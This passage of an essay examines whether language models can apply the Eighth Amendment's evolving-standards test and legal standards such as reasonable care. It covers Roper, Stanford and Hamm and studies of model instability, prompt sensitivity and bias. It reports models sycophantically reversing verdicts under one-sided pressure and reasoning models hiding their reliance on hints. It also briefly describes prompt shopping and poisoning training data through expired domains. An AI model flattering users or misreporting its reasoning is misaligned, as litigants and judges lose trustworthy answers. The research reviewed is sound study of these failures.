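| Of those, states that exempted 17-year-olds | 12 (32%) | 18 (47%) |
| All states that would not execute a 17-year-old offender | 25 or 26 (about half) | 30 (60%) |

The last row gives two figures for 1989 because Scalia mentioned 37 states with the death penalty and 14 without, which adds up to 51. Even this simple count evidently depended on how somebody classified one state.

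Suppose a programmer defines a consensus as more than half the states. If she counts only states with the death penalty, there was no consensus in either year. If she counts all fifty, there was already a bare majority or an even split in 1989. Neither method shows a clear change from no consensus to consensus. The laws changed between the two cases, but so did the Court's way of counting them, and the Court has never said what share is enough.

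Both methods have some merit. A state with no death penalty rejects the execution of 17-year-olds, but its law does not show whether its people think 17-year-olds deserve more leniency than adults, which Scalia took to be the issue.

Jury verdicts are also ambiguous. Lawyers for the prisoners in *Stanford* pointed out that juries seldom sentenced young offenders to death. Scalia replied that young people commit far fewer capital crimes, and that jurors may think the penalty should be rare for the young without thinking it should never be imposed. A machine could correct for the number of crimes, but a low rate of death sentences would still not show whether jurors thought the penalty should be rare or should never be imposed. The majority in *Roper* nevertheless counted the rarity of the penalty as evidence of a consensus against it.

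Justices have also disagreed about using opinion polls. Scalia and three colleagues called polls too uncertain a foundation for constitutional law, so a developer who added simulated poll responses would be using a kind of evidence those four had ruled out.

There is also no formula for weighing a trend in state laws. In 1989 only two states with the death penalty had banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. By 2002 eighteen had, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that rapid change in *Atkins v. Virginia* when it banned such executions everywhere. States moved much more slowly to ban the execution of juvenile offenders. The Court said in *Roper* that the consistent direction of change made up for this, and that the pace might be slow because people had recognised earlier that such executions were wrong. A programmer would therefore have to make a fast trend count in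 the prisoner's favour without making a slow one count against him.

### The Court's own judgement

Christopher Simmons was 17 when he broke into Shirley Crook's house with a younger friend, tied her up and threw her from a railway bridge. He had told his friends that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. At his trial, the defence asked for mercy because of his age, but the prosecutor told the jury that his age was scary and should count against him.

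Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy gave three reasons why youth reduces blame. Young people are more reckless, they are less able to escape bad influences, and their characters are still forming, so even a terrible crime is weak evidence that the offender is beyond reform. Kennedy concluded that neither retribution nor deterrence justified executing young offenders. He accepted that some 17-year-olds might be exceptions, but thought the brutality of a crime could too easily make a jury overlook the offender's youth. The Court therefore barred the death penalty for all crimes committed before the age of 18.

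*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. A machine needs only the dates of the offender's birth and the crime to apply that rule. To draw the line at 18 itself, it would have had to judge, as the justices did, how blameworthy somebody must be before the state may kill him. Research can't settle that question, although better research could show how impulsive 17-year-olds are and whether the threat of execution deters them.

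Language models can write an argument like Kennedy's, and one against it. But people disagree about the moral question, so there is no agreed answer to score either argument against, and this is a problem for training any such system. Some justices have thought that even the Court should leave this step out. In *Stanford*, Scalia and the three justices who joined him wrote that the proper audience for arguments about young people's blameworthiness was "not this Court but the citizenry". In their view, a machine that counted the right laws correctly would have done nearly everything the test requires.

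### A program trained in 2004

Suppose a developer in 2004 trains a program on every decision under the clause so far, much as researchers later did with the Strasbourg court, and enters the facts of Simmons's case. The closest precedent is *Stanford*, which concerned murderers aged 16 and 17, so the program predicts that the courts will uphold the death sentence.

That was a correct statement of the law until 1 March 2005. But Missouri's highest court had set Simmons's sentence aside in 2003 because it found that a national consensus had formed since *Stanford*. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*, Scalia thought his colleagues should have rebuked the Missouri judges for "flagrant disregard" of a binding precedent. Anyone designing a program for a lower court has to decide whether it should follow the Supreme Court's last decision or predict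 the next one.

For a forecast, the obvious remedy is to give recent decisions more weight. If a decision loses half its weight every h years, one that is t years old has a weight of

2^(−t/h).

With h set at five, *Stanford* had a weight of about 0.13 in 2004 and *Atkins* about 0.76, so *Atkins* counted about six times as much. But *Atkins* was about intellectual disability, so it helps Simmons only if the program treats youth as relevantly similar to disability. The Court treated them as similar because both reduce blame. A program might learn that link from the text of the opinions, but not from their dates.

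Forecasting each justice's vote gives a similar result. Four of the five justices in the *Stanford* majority were still on the Court in 2004: William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor, Scalia and Kennedy. Clarence Thomas, who joined the Court later, had dissented in *Atkins*. A program that relied on old votes would have forecast a 5–4 decision to allow the execution. One that gave more weight to recent votes would have forecast 6–3 against it, because O'Connor and Kennedy had both joined the majority in *Atkins*. The real vote was 5–4 against, because Kennedy changed his mind about juveniles and O'Connor did not, so the second program would have got the outcome right and O'Connor's vote wrong.

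The state counts were less helpful. The share of death-penalty states that exempted 17-year-olds rose by about 15 percentage points in 16 years. At that pace it would have reached half in about 2008, three years after the Court ruled.

A program can also follow a trend too far. In 2010 the Court banned life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and in 2012 it banned mandatory life without parole for those who had. A program that had learned this pattern would probably have expected the Court to extend its protection of young offenders again in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021). Instead, the Court held that a judge need not find a juvenile murderer beyond reform before sentencing him to life without parole. New justices had joined the Court by then, and a program could not have predicted their votes from the earlier trend.

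### Does the test still stand?

The Court's recent decisions give little support to the evolving standards of decency test, though the Court has not formally abandoned it. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), it upheld fines and short jail terms for camping in public places and said the clause is mainly about the method or kind of punishment a government may impose.

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama wanted to execute Joseph Smith, whom a federal court had found intellectually disabled. According to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, the state argued that the clause should keep its original meaning, and 14 state attorneys general asked the Court to drop the evolving standards test. The Court dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without a ruling. Justice Thomas dissented, calling for the Court to overrule *Atkins*. He wrote that the Court "has stopped using" evolving standards,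 citing *Grants Pass*, *Jones* and several other cases. None of those cases overruled *Atkins* or *Roper*, and no other justice joined his opinion.

Lower courts must therefore still follow both precedents. A forecaster has a harder task because it must also estimate the chance that the Court will change the test before applying it.

*Hamm* also shows how much can remain in dispute after the Court has made the value judgement. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires an IQ of 70 or below, along with serious difficulties in everyday life that began in childhood. Smith scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests, with an average of 74.6 and a median of 74. If each test has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3, and his true score probably lies between 72 and 77. But the 72 taken alone could reflect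 a true score of 69, one standard error lower.

Justice Samuel Alito thought relying on the bottom of the range for the lowest score was indefensible, and listed methods he considered better, such as the median or a composite score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that none of the three experts at Smith's hearing, including Alabama's, had combined the scores by formula; all had considered them together with his history and abilities. She also quoted an earlier decision, which called intellectual disability "a condition, not a number". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores.

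A machine can calculate any of these figures instantly. Choosing between them depends partly on whether it is worse to execute a man who is disabled or to spare one who is not, and on how far evidence about his daily life should be able to outweigh his scores.

### A moral principle or a historical meaning

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what the clause means. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it states a moral principle. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he wants his children to avoid what really is unfair, even if one of his examples turns out to be mistaken. On Dworkin's reading, the people who adopted the clause likewise forbade whatever is cruel, not just the punishments they thought cruel. Judges therefore have to decide what is cruel, and the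 widespread use of hanging in 1791 doesn't settle whether hanging is.

Originalists believe that the meaning of the Constitution was fixed when the country adopted it. In his dissent in *Hamm*, Thomas argued that the clause covers only methods of punishment that are "savage" or "barbarous" and that had fallen out of use by the founding, such as disembowelling a prisoner alive. On this reading, *Stanford* was an easy case. As Scalia noted there, eighteenth-century common law had a rebuttable presumption that children under 14 could not commit a serious crime, and in theory a court could sentence a child of eight to death.

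On Dworkin's reading, a machine would have to make a moral judgement about cruelty, and state laws would be at most evidence of what other people think. On Thomas's reading, it would mainly have to search old dictionaries, statutes and debates. Calvert (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, reports that federal appeals judge John K. Bush thinks AI may eventually help originalists find what a provision meant to the public when it was adopted.

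Such a search could correct factual mistakes about the eighteenth century, but it could not settle the disagreement between Thomas and Dworkin. The two could agree about every document and still disagree about whether the founders had outlawed certain practices or cruelty itself. Originalists also need judgement to assess new methods of punishment. No one in 1791 had an opinion about execution by nitrogen gas, which Alabama first used in 2024, so someone has to decide whether it is relevantly like the tortures the founders feared.

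### Choosing a method for the model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden tested what happens when the user of a language model makes this choice, and when she does not. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as Supreme Court justices in two real cases. One was about whether states could ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb, and the other was about whether universities could consider race in admissions. The real Court abandoned its precedents in both cases.

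Each model decided each case under four sets of instructions. The first named no method. The second called for the liberal approach of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who thought that constitutional meaning develops over time. The third briefly called for originalism. The fourth described originalism at length and stressed that the original meaning is often unclear, in which case a judge may consider precedent and moral reasoning. Under this fourth set, a meaning was clear only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it.

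| Instructions | Abortion | Race in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Keep precedent | Keep precedent |
| Liberal, evolving meaning | Keep precedent | Keep precedent |
| Originalism, short description | Overrule | Overrule |
| Originalism, long description | Keep precedent | Overrule |

The two models gave the same answer every time. The bottom right entry may be wrong, because Coan and Surden write elsewhere in the article that the long description led the models to keep precedent in both cases. Either way, two descriptions of the same philosophy produced opposite results on abortion.

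The models may not have applied originalism very well. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows affirmative action, yet the models ruled it unconstitutional. Coan and Surden suggest that the models gave the conservative answer because they associated originalism with conservative politics.

Coan and Surden also gave each model standard arguments against its decision and asked it to rewrite the opinion. The models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The request to "rewrite your decision" may have encouraged it, since the models received arguments for only one side.

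Coan and Surden stress that this was a small demonstration. The models are now several generations old, and neither read the parties' briefs. The results still fit an earlier point in the argument, because with no method specified, both models followed precedent and so differed from what the Court did, as the imaginary program of 2004 would have.

Coan and Surden conclude more broadly that a judge who uses a model moves value judgements elsewhere, for example into the wording of the prompt, rather than eliminating them. They call this the law of conservation of judgment. If the prompt doesn't specify a method of interpretation, the model selects one without stating which. Their shorter article, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), gives an example from the Third Amendment, which forbids housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked ChatGPT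 and Claude whether the amendment stops a state governor from moving into somebody's house. ChatGPT answered that it does not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered that it does, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from the government.

A trial judge has less choice than these examples suggest. *Roper* and *Atkins* bind her whatever she thinks of originalism, so she can properly instruct a model to apply them. The choice becomes difficult when no precedent settles the question, as with a new method of execution, and at the Supreme Court, which can replace the test.

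### Tests on human rights and judicial philosophy

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a machine can judge that a punishment is cruel and unusual under the Eighth Amendment. The Strasbourg predictors dealt with a similar ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, but under a European treaty and mostly using accounts of the facts written after the decision. Two benchmarks from October 2026 test related abilities.

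Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote the 1,124 questions in *UDHRBench* about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose Article 5 forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment. They put the questions to four models and labelled whether each answer respected the right at stake. They found that 11% of ChatGPT's answers, 36% of Gemini's and 42% of Grok's went against the Declaration. The figure for Fanar, a Qatari model, was 10%, but Fanar gave no usable answer to another 12% of the questions. The questions were meant to be hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

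One question about Article 5 was whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT answered yes, citing respect for his autonomy. Raad and colleagues marked this wrong because they hold that consent has no legal standing there. Their view is debatable, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a later treaty, forbids medical experiments on anyone "without his free consent", so the issue may be whether a man awaiting execution can consent freely. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and labelled the answers, so the score on a question like this partly measures agreement with them.

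The researchers then used models to grade the answers. Each model had to label 711 answers that the researchers had called partly aligned as either "aligned" or "misaligned". Given the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini called 62% of them misaligned, while Fanar called 91% of them aligned. The cases that reach the Supreme Court are also borderline, so a court that relied on one of these models would also be choosing how strict to be.

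The other benchmark, from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is about the philosophies of individual judges. It uses 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. People with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion, including whether it treated constitutional meaning as fixed or evolving. They agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often. Current models can therefore recognise an originalist opinion roughly as well as trained readers.

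Applying a philosophy proved harder. Zheng and colleagues gave ten models the facts of each case and asked how a justice would answer the main legal question. With no information about the justice, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they remembered the decisions. The researchers then added a profile of the justice's philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, without naming the justice. The models predicted 41% of the dissenters' answers correctly, up from 9%, but their accuracy for justices in the majority fell from 91% to 83%. Overall accuracy, which the study's design fixed at 50% without the profile, rose to 62%. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%.

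Giving more weight to a justice's recent opinions barely raised the average gain, from 11.7 to 11.9 percentage points, and relying only on the latest evidence of each tendency lowered it to 8.8. The cases came from every area of law, so the figures may not hold for punishment in particular. Memory of the outcomes also affected all the figures. When a state tries a new punishment, a model will have no decision to remember and will have to rely on the arguments and on whichever philosophy somebody has given it.

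## How stable and even-handed are the answers?

No instrument measures reasonable care the way a speed gun measures speed, but a driver can still test a machine's finding that she failed to take it. She can ask whether the finding would change if the machine were run again, if the wording were slightly different, or if she were richer. If it would, something other than the facts and the law influenced the result, whichever answer was right.

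Courts care about stability and even-handedness even when either result would be defensible. James Shull, a Virginia judge, settled a hard child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench, although the child's interests might well have supported either outcome.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Grimmelmann's earlier blog summary, The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), describes two gaps that any such method has to close. The reliability gap concerns whether the method gives consistent results, and the epistemic gap concerns whether it measures what its supporters think it measures. Closing the first gap doesn't close the second, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports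 a test in which a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times each under slightly different conditions. It was right every time on 17 questions and gave the same wrong answer every time on two.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 decisions of American federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times for each case. To make the answers as repeatable as possible, they set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, to zero.

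A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, but OpenAI fixed its temperature at a higher setting.

Nobody outside the companies that run the models can be sure why identical requests get different answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the computers may add up long lists of rounded numbers in a different order each time, or that the requests may run on different hardware. A tiny difference in the results can change which token is most likely, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

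Their definition of instability is strict. If a model gives its less common answer with probability q on each run, the chance that this answer turns up at least once in 20 runs is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

If q is only 5%, that chance is 64%. Many of the questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable had only one or two stray answers.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers by the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case, all three models were inconsistent from run to run about whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. A litigant who received only one answer could not tell that another run might produce the opposite one.

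Human judges disagreed about these cases too. Two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one will differ two times out of three. But the researchers chose these cases because the judges had split, and disagreement between judges is not the same as one judge contradicting herself. It is hard to test whether a judge contradicts herself, because she will probably remember a file she has seen before.

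Newer models are more consistent, though not uniformly. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 set-ups of newer models the facts of their 15 split appeals without any legal argument. Each set-up gave its usual answer between 71% and 97% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large allowance for reasoning was the most consistent. In ten pairs of closely related set-ups, the one that reasoned more was more consistent in six pairs and less consistent in four.

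Tests outside law give similar results. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a question or added a random string to it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average near 14% for two models, whose answers never changed on some questions and split almost evenly on others. These figures are shares of runs, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report shares of questions, so the newer figures can look much better even if the models are no more stable.

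### Changing the words or the model

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputed legal questions and found that models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, used his figures to estimate how often the verdict itself would flip. They have an interest in the result, since Choi was testing an approach they had proposed. For GPT-4.1, they calculate that the verdict flips on at most 3% of the paraphrases for two questions and on 2–9% for a third. For the other two, the ranges are 28–52% and 31–47%, so the wording of the question could decide the case.

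Even these estimates are uncertain. Arbel and Hoffman point out that Choi measured the models' confidence in two ways, which gave very different results. For one question, at least 28% of the paraphrases flip the verdict by one measure, and at most 3.5% do by the other.

Arbel and Hoffman also ask what critics are comparing the models with. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. They calculate that a typical person's answer was 21–23 percentage points from the average human answer, while the models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points from it. This is only limited reassurance, because a judge would consult a model to find out what people in general think, and on these figures she would do about as well by asking one stranger. The comparison also concerns differences between people, not how much one person's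 answer changes when the question is reworded.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested rewording on a larger scale. They asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways, such as whether John was covered, whether he was not covered, and whether the model disagreed that he was covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

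That result makes current models look worse than they probably are. Some of the questions contain double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most fully trained of them, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes, though it gave the same verdict on all nine in only five. On the plainest version of the question, its scores could predict the majority view of human respondents 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

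Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", in which a party keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer the party wants. One of them, Brandon Waldon, had already shown with other researchers that small edits to a prompt could produce the desired answer in two legal disputes.

Changes that have nothing to do with the question can also affect the answer. Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School's report after a panel discussion. Telling a model that "Red is the best color in the world" influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. The same model could also give a different answer a few months later. Chen argued that a person would probably answer the tomato question the same way after six months. That seems likely, but it is less certain that a person's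 view of what counts as reasonable care would stay the same.

Changing the model can affect the answer more than changing the wording. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal had come along and the other party could be fully compensated for its loss. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference.

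GPT-5 answered a contract question the same way every time and Claude did so nearly every time, but they gave opposite answers, so repeating the question to either model alone would not have revealed the disagreement. People also disagree on this question, since some think of a contract as a promise and others as a choice between performing and paying. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing between such philosophies.

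### Better arguments

To measure how far advocacy sways a model, Suttle and Lillis had four language models act as advocates and write 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every appeal. The researchers paired arguments by different advocates at random and asked each of their 20 set-ups to decide as a court would. Since each advocate was as likely to argue for one side as for the other, it would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

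|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

This is 0 if both win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all the pairings, the more persuasive advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the model judging. The table gives results for some of the judges. The last two columns come from follow-up tests. One reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and the other gave the judge an argument against the answer it had reached on its own.

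| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-up tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

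A judge should change her mind when the customer's lawyer points out a fact she overlooked, such as that the store's only cleaner was at lunch with nobody covering, but not when the lawyer only repeats the known facts in smoother prose. A model that is swayed by the prose gives an advantage to whichever side can afford the better writer.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these effects. They set copies of the same advocate against each other and gave one copy a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight contests, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32, so legal content evidently had some effect. They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, as the models consistently did. The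 models therefore probably respond in part to features of an argument that trained readers don't value.

A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano had the lowest score in the table, but it reversed most of its verdicts when the order of the arguments was switched. It seems to have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones. One-sided argument swayed the larger commercial models much less, which suggests that their verdicts reflected a stable assessment of the case. More reasoning slightly lowered persuadability in most of the large commercial models, but often raised it in the smaller ones.

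Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it received only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, and note that adding a second advocate largely removes the problem because there is no longer a single user to agree with. They have not run the experiment on human judges, so it is unknown whether an advocate's skill influences these models more than it influences a court.

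### Facts that should not matter

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-juror experiment about a sexual assault trial, using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the jurors. They collected 2,304 responses, varying the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations against him, and how many years passed before the accuser reported the alleged crime.

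The models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for human jurors, but they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the jurors. The models may have required more certainty to convict. Like the people in the original study, they were harsher on white defendants and on men who faced several allegations. A shorter delay in reporting raised the models' estimates of guilt but had little effect on people's. It is debatable whether this is a bias, since a long delay might affect a witness's memory.

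A test that states the defendant's race may also be too obvious to reveal bias. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English than speakers of standard American English, even though nobody had mentioned race.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* is a small study, with ten valid runs per version of each case. In one employment dispute, only the company's prestige changed between versions. In the human benchmark, the prestigious company had to pay three times as much as the ordinary one. The models' ratios ranged from 1.57 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking to 3.02 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ChatGPT's reasoning version was less affected by prestige than its instant version, which had a ratio of 1.98, but it had a stronger tendency to rate someone more favourably because she was a victim.

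The awards also varied widely between runs, from $20 million to $325 million for Gemini and from $8 million to $35 million for ChatGPT 5 Thinking. With only ten runs and that much variation, a modest difference between two averages could easily be due to chance.

Human judges aren't perfectly consistent or even-handed either. A study of Israeli parole hearings found that the rate of favourable rulings fell from about 65% after a meal break to nearly zero before the next, though later researchers attributed much of the pattern to the order of the cases. Arbel and Hoffman also cite evidence that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Hunger and football results don't affect a model, but it may be sensitive to things that would hardly affect a judge, such as a remark about the colour red, and a lawyer is less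 likely to think of checking for those.

### Votes, panels and fixed prompts

The simplest remedy for random variation is to ask the model many times and take the majority answer. If a model finds for the customer 70% of the time, a majority of five runs will favour her about 84% of the time, and a majority of 21 runs about 97%. But if the store should have won, voting makes the wrong answer more frequent. Voting also does little for the closest cases. If the model favours the customer 52% of the time, a majority of 21 runs will favour her only about 57% of the time. The split may be more useful than the verdict, because a judge who sees an 11 to 10 split knows that the model gives her no real help.

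A panel of different models seems more promising, because models tend to be unstable on different questions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 cases, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time, while each agreed with the real court only 53–54% of the time. These figures imply that when the two models agreed, they matched the court about 54% of the time, so their agreement was hardly better evidence of the court's decision than either answer alone.

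The split decisions are an imperfect measure, and the summaries may have made one side look stronger than it was. Chen suggests using agreement between models to identify clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle. That may work if the models also agree under many different wordings, but models that agree about a difficult case may still be wrong. On the contract question, the answer from a panel of models would depend mostly on how many were like GPT-5 and how many were like Claude.

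Courts could prevent prompt shopping by fixing the prompt's wording in advance. They could also run every case with the arguments in both orders and refer the case to a person if the verdict changed. But with a fixed prompt, any slant in the wording will decide close cases. Careful instructions also may not produce the desired kind of judge, as Posner and Saran found when they tried to make GPT-4o less formalist. The model can change too. Suttle and Lillis had to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro partway through their work because the older version was no longer available.

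Arbel and Hoffman propose that the parties to a contract name the model that will interpret it, and specify the version if they don't want later ones to apply. Rizner similarly suggests a "model of record". This might suit two companies that negotiate with each other, but it can't help the customer who slipped on the oil, because she and the store had not agreed on a model before she fell.

Disclosure would at least let a litigant object. Arbel and Hoffman say that a judge who privately runs a contract through a model has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. They want her to tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings she will use, or to appoint a neutral expert. The parties could then rerun the test with other wordings, though a litigant without money or a lawyer probably wouldn't. The model's written reasons may not help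 such a litigant either. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint usually mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) that the judge keeps her discretion because somebody still has to choose the model and the prompt.

### The same mistake in every court

Suppose 1,000 courts each hear a case in which a blind customer slipped on a spill beside a warning sign, and each must decide whether the store took reasonable care. If each judge has a 10% chance of overlooking that the customer couldn't see the sign, and their mistakes are independent, about 100 customers will wrongly lose. The number will rarely be below 70 or above 130. If all the courts use the same model, and there is a 10% chance that it makes this mistake every time, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will probably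 be either 0 or 1,000.

Statisticians express this with a correlation, ρ, between the mistakes of any two courts. If each of n courts errs with probability p, the variance of the number of mistakes is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The standard deviation is about 9.5 mistakes with independent judges (ρ = 0) and 300 with one model that always answers the same way (ρ = 1). Random variation between runs would lower ρ, so making a court system's model more consistent also makes the model's mistakes more alike.

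Using several models would help less than one might expect, because they may fail on the same cases. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models to work out what it had said. The models were right nearly always when the term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. They still did better than people on the unusual contracts. But if courts everywhere relied on such models, the mistakes would mainly affect people in unusual circumstances, such as the blind customer.

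A shared model is also a more rewarding target for manipulation, because a lawyer who discovers a phrase that sways its answers can use it in every court that has adopted the model. Chen described research by Google computer scientists showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains and changing their content.

Disagreement between courts helps the legal system find its mistakes. When federal appeals courts reach different conclusions on the same point of law, the United States Supreme Court has a reason to take a case and settle the point. If every court used the same model, they would seldom disagree, and an appeal court that also used it would probably repeat their errors instead of correcting them. The model's developer could correct a shared mistake everywhere at once, but somebody would have to notice it first,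 and the 1,000 identical rulings against blind customers would look like settled law.

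## If a system gave the same answers as good judges, would it be applying the standard?

Suppose a system decides negligence claims as good judges would, regardless of how the question is worded, and writes opinions that read as well as theirs. It finds that the grocery store should have dealt with the spilled oil within ten minutes, and an experienced judge who reads the same file agrees. Some lawyers would be happy to let the system decide such cases. Others think something would still be missing, though they disagree about what it is.

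### The persuasion test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh argues that we should assess an AI judge by its results rather than how it reaches them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them and reports which ones it found persuasive. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human contestant's do. It does not have to beat the best judges, because most of the people it would replace are not among the best.

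Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the measure because experts disagree about which answers are correct, especially under standards such as reasonableness. A reader can still say whether an opinion convinced her that the result is right, which is different from admiring it as clever. Volokh thinks it would make little sense for her to say that whoever keeps convincing her is bad at judging.

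On this view, a program that can write persuasive briefs needs only one more ability to become a judge. For each possible result r, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(r), and estimates how persuasive the panel would find it, P(M(r)). It then chooses the result for which

P(M(r))

is highest. In the oil case, it would draft one opinion for the customer and one for the store, and issue the stronger. Volokh would test fact-finding separately, by using cases in which the organisers already know which witnesses lied and counting the program's correct answers.

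Some philosophers object that a machine cannot really follow a rule, because it does not share the way of life that gives the rule its point. Volokh responds by imagining two programs. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby. Similarly, for standards such as reasonable care, he does not mind whether a program "really" exercised discretion if its argument convinces a panel.

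Volokh concedes that an AI judge cannot be sincere, since it has no real views, but says it probably has no career to advance by being insincere. He accepts that a machine may be incapable of compassion. But the organisers could ask the panel which decisions are the most compassionate, and the program might win. He thinks we want compassionate judgements, and that a judge need not be compassionate to produce them.

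One weakness of the contest, even if we accept its aim, is that a skilful writer may be able to persuade people of either result. Suppose the program's opinion for the store would convince 70% of experts who read only that opinion, and its opinion for the customer would convince 65% of those who read only that one. If the program rules for the store, most of the panel will agree, but most would also have agreed with the opposite ruling. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation, because lawyers have been trying to sway them for decades. Showing every panellist both opinions would be safer.

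Ten cases are also too few. If the average judge persuades the panel in 70% of cases and the program in only 60%, the program still has a 38% chance of persuading the panel in at least seven cases out of ten. With a hundred cases, its chance of reaching 70 falls to about 2.5%.

In the long run, it might be hard to find a panel. Volokh mentions that if AI replaced every junior lawyer, there might eventually be no human lawyers left to correct its work. Likewise, if AI replaced every judge, there would in time be no retired judges to test later systems.

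### Words without understanding

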